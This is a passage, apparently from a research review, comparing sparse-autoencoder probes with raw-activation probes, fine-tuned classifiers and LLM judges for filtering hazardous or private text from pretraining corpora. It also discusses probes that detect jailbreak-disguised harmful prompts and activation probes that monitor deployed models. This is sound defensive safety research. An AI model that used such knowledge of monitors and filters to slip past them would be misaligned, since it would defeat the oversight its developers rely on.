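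Medicine may also be an unusually favourable test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists harmful capabilities that are closely tied to useful ones as an unsolved problem, with offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as its example. A token filter can separate "catheter" from "chloroplast", but the same description of a software flaw may be useful to both an attacker and a defender.

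### Whether developers use SAE-derived labels

No known public report describes a developer filtering its pretraining data with SAE-derived labels. Rathi is affiliated with Anthropic, so at least one large developer knows the method well, but that is not evidence that Anthropic uses it on its own models.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody labels a whole corpus this way, because developers publish so little about their filters. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a study of document filtering, says that some model providers report filtering data for safety but that none describe how. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the documents released with new models often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much compute this took. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, mentions automated filters for personal data and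 sexual content, and plans for detectors aimed at individual harms, but its description of the safety filtering does not name a classifier.

In Rathi and Radford's method, a small text classifier runs over the corpus, and an SAE is only one possible source of its training labels. So even a fairly detailed description of the method might not mention an SAE.

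## Do sparse-autoencoder features classify better than the raw activations?

The earlier studies that made Rathi and Radford doubt SAE probes tested whether these probes learn from fewer examples and keep working on text that looks different from their training data. Both advantages would be expected if each latent stands for one concept, because a classifier would then need only a few latents.

A probe on sparse-autoencoder latents might need fewer labelled examples than a probe on raw activations because it can use fewer weights. A linear probe on the raw activations of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights, so it can almost always separate 1,000 labelled texts into two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore weak evidence that the probe has learned the concept. A probe on only 16 latents is far less able to fit random labels, although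 choosing those 16 from many thousands restores some of that ability.

A simple argument against the hypothesis is that the latents never contain more information than the activation and usually contain less. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give this as a reason why SAE probes lose. The argument isn't decisive, because a classifier trained on a limited number of examples never uses all the information in its input. It could do better with less information if what remains is easier to learn from.

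### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with probes on raw activations across 113 datasets. Each dataset is a yes-or-no classification task, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a name belongs to a basketball player, or whether a sentence is grammatical. Their main reader model was Gemma 2 9B, with the public Gemma Scope SAEs, and they repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. In the main experiments, both kinds of probe used only the last token of each text.

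The SAE probe was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, fitted on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The probes on raw activations used five methods: logistic regression, the same regression on a smaller set of combined dimensions, nearest neighbours (which gives a text the label of the most similar training texts), XGBoost, and a small neural network.

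When researchers compare this many methods on this many datasets, some SAE probes will score highest by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding SAE probes helps a developer who already has the other methods. In their "quiver of arrows" procedure, where each method is an arrow, the developer tries every available method, keeps the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and measures it on separate test data. They ran this procedure with and without SAE probes and compared the test scores.

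With up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes and clean labels, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes as an option slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen because validation scores are noisy, and a probe that ranks first on them by chance can do worse on the test data than the method it replaced.

They had not expected much from SAEs when data were plentiful, so they went on to four harder conditions:

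| Condition | How they created it | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | between 2 and 1,024 training examples | no average gain |
| Class imbalance | one class made up 5% to 95% of the examples | no average gain |
| Label noise | up to half of the training labels flipped | no average gain |
| Distribution shift | translated or otherwise altered test texts, 8 datasets | often worse than logistic regression |

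In the last two conditions, the labels are corrupted or the test text has changed, so validation data predict test performance poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on raw activations.

These averages include some datasets in the first three conditions on which SAE probes did better, but nobody could have reliably identified them in advance. The imbalance test also went no lower than 5%, whereas hazardous text might make up 0.1% of a corpus or less.

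Dictionary size had little effect on probe performance. SAEs with more active latents per token made better probes, which fits poorly with the hypothesis, since having few active latents is supposed to make each one meaningful. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

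One result on label noise looks more favourable to SAEs. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single SAE latent that fires on ungrammatical text. On the sentences with disputed labels, it agreed with the language models much more often than logistic regression on raw activations did. But the two classifiers were about equally accurate on the corrected labels overall, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences whose original labels were right. A developer could use the latent to find labels worth checking, but using it as the classifier would not improve accuracy.

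### How a weak baseline can flatter an SAE

Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on prompts about biological weapons, and Gallifant and colleagues reported a clearer one on safety datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that both studies used weak raw-activation baselines. Gallifant and colleagues compared latents from the whole text with activations from only the last token. Bricken and colleagues pooled the raw activations across tokens by taking the maximum of each coordinate, which works poorly.

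To see how much this matters, Kantamneni and colleagues took 60 of their datasets and built SAE probes on max-pooled latents. Against activation probes on the last token, the SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when both used only the last token. They then gave the raw activations a better way to use the whole text, which was an attention probe of the form

$$s=\sum_t a_t\,(x_t\cdot v), \qquad a_t=\frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{x_u\cdot q}}.$$

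Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The vector $v$ scores each token for the concept, and $q$ determines how much each token counts. The probe learns both from the labelled examples. In a document with one private address, it can learn to give nearly all the weight to the address tokens. With this baseline available, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that the team wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, but promising early results kept disappearing once it found a strong baseline. However, Goodfire's SAE probe did better on real messages than an attention probe on raw activations.

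### Text unlike the training data

Robustness to unfamiliar text matters more for a corpus filter than a small gain on familiar text, because no training set covers the whole web. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' eight shifted datasets, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when they translated the test sentences into French. They then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on English and did not fire on French.

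A developer reading the description "mentions of living rooms" would have no reason to suspect this. Bricken and colleagues found the opposite when they translated or encoded prompts about biological weapons, as their SAE probe was more robust than the activation probe. Some latents evidently respond to a concept in many languages and others to an English phrase, so robustness to translation depends on which latents a probe uses.

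Kantamneni and colleagues checked whether irrelevant latents caused the probes' losses on shifted text. They asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank the top eight latents for three tasks by relevance, and dropped the lowest-ranked ones. On two of the tasks, cutting the probe to a single latent raised AUC on the shifted text by 0.024 and 0.052. The third task, recognising politicians, seemed to require all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so most of the loss came from relevant latents that stopped working.

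Google DeepMind's interpretability team had expected robustness to be where SAEs proved useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported negative results on detecting harmful intent in prompts to an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 examples, using harmful requests from a safety benchmark and harmless ones from an instruction dataset. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and made others innocent, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. To test robustness, they used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmful requests innocent.

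A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the shifted ones. No single latent could fit even the training examples well. With around 20 latents, the SAE probe was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on the shifted ones. This is the opposite of the prediction that the activation probe would learn superficial patterns and the sparse probe would ignore them.

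The team suspected that the SAE had been trained on too few conversations, so they trained it further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. The experiment and negative results from other groups led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

Two aspects of this test worked against the SAE probe. The activation probe was nearly perfect, so the SAE probe could hardly have beaten it. The team had also used SAE latents to clean the data before the comparison. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts included questions, which the team noticed through a latent for question marks. Without the cleaning, the activation probe might have relied on question marks and done worse on the shifted prompts. Smith and colleagues mention this, but think they could have found the problem by other means.

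Harmful intent also differs from the toxicity that the Qwen Team detected with one or two latents. Abusive wording is often recognisable in any context, but harmful intent depends on what the user wants done with the words, so the same dangerous sentence can occur in both harmful and harmless prompts. A developer filtering a corpus faces both kinds of problem. Removing slurs is more like detecting toxicity, while separating a recipe for a toxin from a hospital's guide to treating its victims requires a judgement about purpose, similar to detecting harmful intent.

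### Choosing one latent by its description

Both sets of experiments used labelled examples to choose latents. A developer without labels has to rely on descriptions, and Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how well that works for single latents in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, they had a language model write texts that contain it, using 144 examples for training and about 72 for testing. The test sets included deliberately difficult negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense.

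They tested two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The simplest supervised method, difference in means, averages the activations of positive and negative examples separately and subtracts one average from the other:

$$w=\bar{x}_{\text{positive}}-\bar{x}_{\text{negative}}, \qquad \text{score}=x\cdot w.$$

These are some of the average results:

| Method | Uses labelled examples | AUC |
|---|---|---|
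| Difference in means on raw activations | yes | 0.942 |
| Linear activation probe | yes | 0.940 |
| LLM judge | no | 0.929 |
| Best single latent, chosen with labels | yes | 0.917 |
| Word counts with logistic regression | yes | 0.914 |
| The latent with the matching description | no | 0.695 |

The last row is a poor result because every concept came from the description of a latent in the SAE. Even so, these latents often failed to fire on texts that fit their descriptions, or fired on texts that did not. Choosing a latent with labelled examples instead raised the average from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAE usually had a useful latent, but it was not the one whose description matched the concept. Wu and colleagues partly attribute the problem to the descriptions, which tend to focus on individual tokens and miss broader ideas.

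For the medical filter, Rathi and Radford used layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. *AxBench* also tested layer 31, in the instruction-tuned version of the model, and a latent chosen by its description had an AUC of only 0.659 there. Rathi and Radford's labels are probably much better than this figure suggests, because they screened the descriptions and required two latents to agree, but the figure shows why they needed those precautions.

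The way Wu and colleagues made the data gave the supervised methods some advantage. One language model wrote the positive examples, and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones, so a trained classifier could score well partly by recognising the writer's style. Plain word counts also worked well, which suggests that the texts contained easy clues. The difficult negatives limit this advantage, because the same language model wrote them and the positives.

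Wu and colleagues also made the test more like a corpus by adding 3,600 negatives per concept, so that only about 1% of texts contained the concept. The methods ranked in roughly the same order. SAEs also did badly in the second part of the benchmark, which tests steering a model's output. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes that part and argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering, but this does not bear directly on classification.

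*AxBench* tests one latent at a time, so it gives little evidence about classifiers that combine many. Smith and colleagues' results suggest that combining latents helps a lot, since probes with five or more performed almost as well as the activation probe.

### What the SAE discards

An SAE reconstructs each activation $x$ imperfectly, as $\hat{x}$. An SAE probe doesn't receive the reconstruction error, $r=x-\hat{x}$, as input. Bricken and colleagues tested whether this error contains anything useful for detecting prompts about biological weapons. They trained a logistic regression on the error alone, then gave its predicted probability to the SAE probe as an additional input. Where the SAE probe had done worse than the activation probe, this closed the gap.

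Surprisingly, the classifier trained only on the SAE's reconstruction error did about as well as either probe. This suggests that the information the SAE failed to capture was enough to perform the task.

Bricken and colleagues did not investigate further, but they suggest that shrinkage may be responsible. The amount by which the L1 penalty shrinks a latent stays in the error and points in the same direction. In the earlier single-latent example, with $\lambda=1$:

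| Correct value of the latent | Value after shrinkage | Left in the error |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Each concept that the SAE detects leaves a trace in the error that doesn't depend on how strongly the concept was present. The error therefore roughly records which concepts are in the text, and a classifier can learn to use this information. The error also contains weak concepts that the SAE reduced to zero, which are missing from the latents. If this explanation is right, most of the information in the error is also in the latents.

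Shrinkage can't be the whole explanation for the gap between SAE and activation probes, because the gap also appears with SAEs that avoid an L1 penalty, such as the Gemma Scope SAEs. These leave a latent's value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and set it to zero otherwise. Smith and colleagues trained one linear probe on activations rebuilt by such an SAE and another on the originals. The probe on the rebuilt activations had an AUC 0.0018 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on shifted prompts. After the SAE was trained further on chat data, the AUC was still 0.039 lower.

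A loss of 0.048 lowers the AUC from about 0.999 to about 0.951. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier set to catch 95% of harmful prompts would wrongly flag well under 1% of harmless ones at the higher AUC and about 24% at the lower one.

The SAE had evidently lost information that mattered little on familiar prompts but a lot on unfamiliar ones. A developer would not notice the loss by testing on held-out examples from the training set.

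### Whether a perfect SAE would do better

These results show that current SAEs lose information and often fail to isolate the right concepts. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, thinks that even a probe built on a perfect SAE, one that broke activations down into the right concepts and lost nothing, might not generalise much better than an ordinary activation probe. The experiments test whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts. Marks considers this hypothesis reasonable, but he thinks the arguments for it are fairly weak and that it could be false however good the SAE is.

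A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that he would have been content with an SAE probe that came close to the activation probe. He thought the large gap implied that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. Either the model has no concept of harmful intent or the SAE is not good enough to find it, and in both cases the SAE is worse at a task people care about.

Both points can be right. The gap counts against SAE probes for a developer choosing a classifier today, whatever its cause. Somebody deciding whether to fund better SAEs needs to know the cause, which the experiments don't identify. Smith and colleagues list several possibilities, and say they have become less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat linear probes on unfamiliar text. Superficial patterns such as formatting may have latents as clear as the relevant ones, in which case a sparse probe wouldn't necessarily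 favour the relevant ones.

They also suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, because it depends partly on the values of whoever wrote the labelling rules. Data filters have the same problem. Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine mostly followed their exam questions, and no language model is likely to have a concept that matches it exactly. A probe trained on labelled examples can learn such a definition directly. With a perfect SAE, the developer would still have to build the definition from the model's own concepts.

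Marks thinks a fairer test would use human understanding to include or exclude particular latents, instead of only limiting their number. A person who knows that academic formatting has nothing to do with biological weapons can remove the formatting latent, even without labelled examples that would reveal the classifier's mistake. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, with the language model o1 in place of the person, and found modest gains. Rathi and Radford also relied on what the latents mean to select medical ones, but they never compared their selection with an activation probe trained on equally fine-grained labels.

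### Why Goodfire found the opposite

Goodfire found, to its surprise, that SAE probes detected personal information in real messages better than activation probes did. It offers four hypotheses for why this result differs from earlier work, and the other studies provide some evidence on each.

One possible explanation is that the change from synthetic messages to real ones was larger than the shifts in earlier tests. However, large shifts do not always favour an SAE. Translating English sentences into French is also a drastic change, and it disabled the "living room" latent.

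Goodfire also points to its smaller dictionary, with eight latents per activation entry, which should reduce feature splitting. Kantamneni and colleagues included SAEs with about 16,000 latents, fewer than five per activation entry, and found that size mattered little. But they tested this with 1,024 training examples and no distribution shift, while Goodfire's hypothesis is mainly about small training sets and unfamiliar text.

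Goodfire's work also differs from earlier studies in that it labelled individual tokens, while they classified whole prompts. The comparisons by Kantamneni, Smith, Wu and their colleagues don't test the effect of this difference. Of the four differences, it is the most relevant to anyone who wants to remove parts of documents, and it would be easy to test directly on public web text.

The last hypothesis is that Goodfire's SAE probes did better because much of the data was in Japanese, which fits its finding that they had no advantage in English.

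Another possible cause is the classifier trained on the latents. Goodfire's random forest can use combinations of latents that Kantamneni and colleagues' logistic regression can't, so it may extract more useful information from an SAE.

In a February 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space, Myra Deng of Goodfire described the Rakuten result as an exception. She said the company had first tried SAE probes for many detection tasks, including hallucinations, harmful intent and personal information, but in many cases probes on raw activations seemed to perform better. She attributed the good Rakuten result largely to a noisier dataset, and said SAEs had shown no such advantage when the data were good.

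This is informative because Goodfire has a commercial interest in interpretability and would presumably have liked its SAEs to perform better. But Deng gave no figures for the unpublished tasks, and her explanation is hard to reconcile with the controlled tests, in which randomly flipping labels gave SAEs no average advantage. She may have meant a broader kind of noise, including synthetic examples that only roughly resemble real messages.

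### An SAE for one narrow problem

*Sieve* (Karvonen, Pai and colleagues, 2024) provides the other main example of an SAE outperforming its baselines. A company wanted a language model to avoid regular expressions when writing fuzz tests, which feed a program random inputs to see whether it breaks. According to Marks, the company had already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers. Karvonen and colleagues used SAE latents to detect regular expressions as the model produced them and steer the model away from them. This worked better than using directions found by supervised probes on the raw activations.

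Several conditions favoured the SAE, including the scarcity of labelled data. A regular expression is a distinctive pattern that an SAE can easily capture, which is why Smith and colleagues call this setting somewhat niche. Karvonen and colleagues had also trained their SAEs on a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions, so the SAEs were well suited to the task. This training took only about nine hours on an A100 graphics processor.

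The task in *Sieve* was also to control a model's output, which depends on more than accurate detection. In *AxBench*, latents chosen with labels were far better at detection than latents chosen by description, but slightly worse at steering. *Sieve* is therefore only indirect evidence about labelling a corpus. Together with the biology-heavy SAE of Bricken and colleagues, it suggests that an SAE is most likely to do well when its training text is rich in the concept it is meant to detect.

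### What companies use to monitor their models

Large developers have adopted activation probes to monitor deployed models. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* and the monitoring system for Google's Gemini models that Kramár and colleagues described in 2026 both include probes on raw activations. Both systems check traffic and do not filter training data.

The companies' choice of raw activations is only weak evidence about accuracy, because they might have made it even if an SAE were slightly more accurate. A deployed model computes its activations anyway, so a linear probe on them adds almost no computation, while an SAE would add a large matrix multiplication for every token. Rakuten's system has to run a separate reader model in either case, so an SAE's extra computation matters less there.

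### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues try to reconcile the failures with the successes by separating tasks where the user already knows the concept from tasks where the user wants to find it. In probing and steering, the user specifies a concept in advance, such as basketball players, and the method acts on it. In other tasks, the user wants to find the concepts. A researcher might ask what makes people click on a headline, and get back a list that includes surprise, protest and direct questions. An activation probe can't be trained until someone has chosen a concept to look for. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for this second kind of task, because an SAE produces thousands of candidate concepts without anyone having to name them first.

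A data filter usually targets something the developer already knows it wants to remove, such as addresses or instructions for growing pathogens. The developer can write a definition and have a language model label examples. For that job, the controlled comparisons mostly favour a probe on raw activations. Peng and colleagues do not rule out SAEs for this use, and they cite Goodfire's work as a promising result, particularly on cost.

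An SAE can help when a developer does not know everything that a corpus contains. A filter for medical text might be deleting chemistry lectures, or a collection of scraped forums might include a kind of abuse that nobody thought to define. The SAE can show which latents are unusually active in the deleted text or in a new source, and the developer can then decide whether to write a rule for any of them. Once the developer has named the concept and collected some examples, a probe on raw activations can be used for the labelling instead.

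## How accurate are they beside trained text classifiers and LLM judges?

In August 2025, two groups published experiments on removing hazardous knowledge from pretraining data. Both used classifiers trained on the text itself rather than probes. Neither group started with a set of labelled hazardous web pages, and their workarounds limit what we can conclude from their accuracy figures.

### A blocklist followed by a trained classifier

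EleutherAI wanted to remove text containing dual-use biological knowledge, which could help with either medicine or weapons. Its first labels came from the creators of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. They had sorted scientific papers into 24,453 that contain such knowledge and 66,360 on general biology.

The filter has two stages. The first uses a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text, which Llama 3.3 70B extracted from 15,231 of the hazardous papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus. The rest go to the second stage, a ModernBERT-large model that EleutherAI fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. Because the expert labels covered only papers, EleutherAI had a language model rewrite some of the papers as lectures, exams and articles, and had Llama label about 75,000 web documents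 that the blocklist had flagged.

On held-out papers and rewrites, the blocklist found 98% of the hazardous documents with a precision of 58%. When EleutherAI added the labelled web documents, precision fell to 44% and recall stayed at 98%. EleutherAI concludes that the filter probably removes the vast majority of hazardous documents, but the test supports this only for papers and their rewrites. The blocklist had already flagged every web document in the test, so its recall on them is necessarily 100%, and every harmless one counts as a false alarm. The test therefore excluded any web page that explains a dangerous method in plain words and uses fewer than two of the listed terms.

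Llama's labels give a rough estimate of the blocklist's precision on the web. The blocklist flags 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and Llama labelled only about 11% of those as hazardous. If its labels are correct, nearly nine in ten flags are false alarms.

EleutherAI then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more scientific and instructional text. For one filtered model, it used the blocklist alone throughout. For another, it added ModernBERT for the last 50 billion tokens. The table shows the models' accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. The right-hand column leaves out questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone.

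| Filter | All questions | Without guessable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.79% | 43.20% |
| Blocklist throughout | 39.91% | 34.68% |
| Blocklist, with ModernBERT in the last phase | 41.16% | 33.87% |

ModernBERT cut the share of documents removed in the last phase from 9.36% to 4.96%, and the model's accuracy on the harder questions stayed about the same. EleutherAI got this result by setting a very low threshold, so that the classifier flags a document if any chunk has a hazard probability above about 1%.

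The false alarms had little effect on ordinary benchmarks. Using the blocklist alone throughout lowered the average score by less than one percentage point, and using both stages throughout raised it slightly. Evidently, a corpus of this size can lose several per cent of its documents, most of them harmless, without much loss of general knowledge.

The filtered models' WMDP scores also stayed well below the unfiltered model's after fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous papers. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, 230,000 tokens were enough to undo a medical filter. A difference in measurement may explain the gap. Glarou and Jaggi measured average loss on medical papers, which a model can improve by picking up the field's vocabulary and style, whereas WMDP tests knowledge of particular facts. The filtered models could still answer biology questions when the prompt included a passage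 containing the answer.

### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

The second group worked at Anthropic. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, looked for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and compared six ways of finding it:

- a small language model, fine-tuned on labelled harmful and harmless text
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an LLM judge, with a written definition of harmful content
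- the same judge with a definition that focused on a different aspect
- a comparison of two language models, which flags a document if a model that has seen harmful text predicts it much better than an ordinary one does
- a fastText classifier
- a search for names from a list of dangerous substances and similar terms

They had no labelled documents to test these on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce the harmless documents, and a version of it without refusal training answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. The judge with the first definition scored highest on this set, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned model at 0.94.

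The judge was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the fine-tuned classifier. They also tried a two-step filter that ran the judge after the classifier. Despite the judge's high score, this filter worked less well than the classifier alone, and a model trained on its output did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered text.

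Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn the definition from examples. Either way, a lead of 0.02 in F1 on synthetic text did not show which method would work better on the corpus. Anthropic had a similar problem with a classifier that monitors user conversations for nuclear-weapons content. The classifier flagged harmless discussions of current events, a grey area that synthetic data had not captured well.

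With the fine-tuned classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 33\%$$

of what the model knew beyond chance. On the same measure, EleutherAI's blocklist removed 46%, counting all questions. That does not make it the better filter, because the models and the questions differed, and Anthropic chose a threshold that caused no significant drop on general knowledge, code or prose. Results on mathematics were noisier, rising at some thresholds and falling at others.

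Rathi and Radford cite both experiments as the starting point for their token filter. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter slightly improved their models' predictions of the remaining general text, lowering loss by 0.02 to 0.03 at all four model sizes. This is probably because the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so they saw more general text when the medical documents were removed.

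### How a judge is prompted, and how it errs

To prompt an LLM judge, the developer defines the property and specifies the answer format. Jiang and colleagues, for example, ask the judge to look for explicit and implicit signs of a property, write three to five sentences of reasoning, and finish with YES or NO. They also tell it to answer NO if unsure. This instruction acts as a threshold, since removing it would presumably raise recall and lower precision, but the size of the effect is unknown without a test.

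The answer can change when the prompt's wording changes and its meaning does not. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this for 25 judges on 880 items. One pair of prompts asked whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate", for instance. A judge may also disagree with itself when it receives an identical prompt twice, so they subtracted that effect:

$$\Delta = \text{agreement between two wordings} - \text{agreement between two identical runs}$$

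If a judge gives the same answer on 97% of items when a prompt is repeated but on only 91% when it is reworded, rewording has lowered its agreement by six percentage points. Across the judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four benchmark tasks, and on two of them the loss was large enough to matter in practice by the study's own standard. Larger models were not reliably more stable than smaller ones in the same family.

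Rating a summary's coherence from one to five was the least stable task, with a loss about three times that of the next worst task. It was still the worst when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to two categories, so the five-point scale was not the only cause. Harm, like coherence, is a matter of degree, so a developer who asks for a harm score to have an adjustable threshold may get less consistent labels than one who asks whether a text contains a street address.

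Other tests also show that small changes to a prompt can affect LLM annotations. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that rearranging the clauses of one prompt moved annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Swapping in synonyms moved them by only about 3 points, which was not statistically significant. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) finds that this sensitivity is especially serious in tasks that call for interpretation, and that a majority vote over several prompts removes only part of it.

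Borderline texts seem to cause much of the inconsistency. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put ten questions to two judges 20 times each, using two equivalent prompts. One of the prompts produced more inconsistent verdicts, mainly on questions that were already close calls under the other. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which used 64 prompts per text, disagreement between prompts was generally higher on texts that people also disagreed about, although this varied between models. A developer could run two or three prompts on a sample and send the texts with mixed verdicts to a person.

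Running the same prompt again does not fix a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 2,377 student essays, most of them three times. Averaging two runs was enough to make a judge's score reproducible, but the averages were still generally less accurate than a second trained human marker. The judges' correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the strictest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Correlation, like AUC, ignores a constant shift in scores, so it can't reveal a difference in strictness.

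Strictness also changed between model versions. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found a shift in every pair, of up to 133 points. A provider withdrew one of the judges partway through the study. If a developer labels half a corpus before such an upgrade and half after it, the two halves will be filtered with different strictness even though the prompt is the same. Sunkavalli recommends fixing the version where possible and rescoring a small set of texts at intervals. Rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, and 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to correct most of the error that calibration can correct.

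Asking several questions in one prompt causes another kind of error, because a judge's overall assessment of a text affects all its answers. Using a separate prompt for each question halved this effect in Sunkavalli's test. A developer who wants labels for abuse, personal information and hazardous knowledge may therefore get more independent answers from three prompts than from one. All of these results come from marking essays, and nobody has repeated them on hazardous web documents.

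### When the judge also supplies the right answers

Researchers often use an LLM judge's labels as the ground truth for testing other classifiers, because human labels are expensive. The test then measures agreement with the judge, so a classifier scores lower when it correctly labels an example the judge got wrong, and higher when it repeats the judge's mistake.

With rare content, this can reverse a ranking. Take the earlier example of a million documents, 1,000 of them hazardous, and suppose that the judge has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 10,940 documents, of which 950 are hazardous. A perfect classifier flags exactly the 1,000 hazardous ones. Scored against the judge's labels, it gets a precision of 95% but a recall of only $950/10{,}940$, or 9%, and its F1 is

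$$\frac{2\times 950}{1{,}000+10{,}940}\approx 0.16.$$

If the judge's labels are treated as correct, a small model that copied the judge, including its false alarms, would score 1.0. A perfect classifier would lose points wherever the judge was wrong, but on a test set with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents it would still score 0.97, so the problem would be easy to miss.

Chen and colleagues' test had a related weakness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the documents and powered the highest-scoring classifier, and its own writing may have been unusually easy for it to classify. Such circularity can also favour an SAE, as when Rathi and Radford measured their small classifiers against labels from SAE latents.

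A modest amount of human labelling can show which of two methods is better if it goes to documents on which they disagree. Where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. In the example, the judge is wrong about all 10,040 documents on which it disagrees with the perfect classifier, so a person could tell that the classifier is better by reading a random 50 of them.

### Thousands of labels from one pass

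Jiang and colleagues tested whether an SAE's thousands of labels make it better than a prompted language model at finding patterns nobody has asked about.

In one experiment, they planted odd combinations in a sample of the Pile, a large public corpus. They added ten texts of one kind to 990 ordinary ones. The planted texts were in Croatian with many emojis, explained baseball rules in slang, or argued for conservative economics in an academic tone. To find such combinations, they measured how much more often two latents occur together in a text than chance would predict. If $P(i)$ is the share of texts with latent $i$ and $P(i,j)$ the share with both, the measure is

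$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\ln P(i,j)}.$$

Normalized pointwise mutual information is 1 when two latents always occur together and 0 when they are independent. If a Croatian latent and an emoji latent both fire on the same ten of 1,000 texts and nowhere else, the value is 1. If the emoji latent also fires on 50 other texts, the value drops to 0.61. Jiang and colleagues then kept only pairs whose descriptions had little in common, to exclude obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

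The SAE recovered all the planted combinations. A language model given the same 1,000 texts and asked for up to ten correlations found the planted ones on some orderings of the texts and missed them on others, even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from its answers. In a larger test, with ten batches of 1,000 texts and 1% of the texts planted, the language model found the baseball combination in all ten batches but the Croatian combination in only one.

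The SAE's success depended on its size and on someone knowing what to look for. An SAE with about 16,000 latents for the much smaller Gemma 2 2B recovered none of the combinations, probably because it lacked the relevant latents; none of its latent descriptions mentioned Croatian or Slavic languages, for example. The method also returns a long list of pairs, and Jiang and colleagues used keywords to find the planted ones. On an unfamiliar corpus, a person would have to read through the list.

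The method found a real correlation in the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open language model. Latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts occurred together with latents for hope in the answers, because many answers to mathematical problems ended with the stock phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu 3 had learned the phrase and also used it on some programming questions. The language model used as a baseline did not find this correlation.

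In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues compared whole datasets, mostly different chatbots' answers to the same prompts. They calculated how often each latent occurs in each dataset, took the 200 largest differences, and had a language model summarise them as up to ten hypotheses. One hypothesis was that Grok 4 asks for clarification more often than nine other models. A judge then checked how often each hypothesis held. On average, these hypotheses described larger differences than those from two methods that used only language models, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. The saving was greatest when they compared many datasets, because the SAE needs to process each text only once.

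The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had also proposed the hypotheses in the methods without an SAE. Any bias towards its own hypotheses would have favoured those methods, so it doesn't explain the SAE's lead. The lead depended on the task. When the true difference was a film genre, asking GPT-5 directly scored 0.90 on similarity to the right answer, and the SAE scored 0.75. When it was a change of tone, GPT-5 scored 0.78 and the SAE 0.80.

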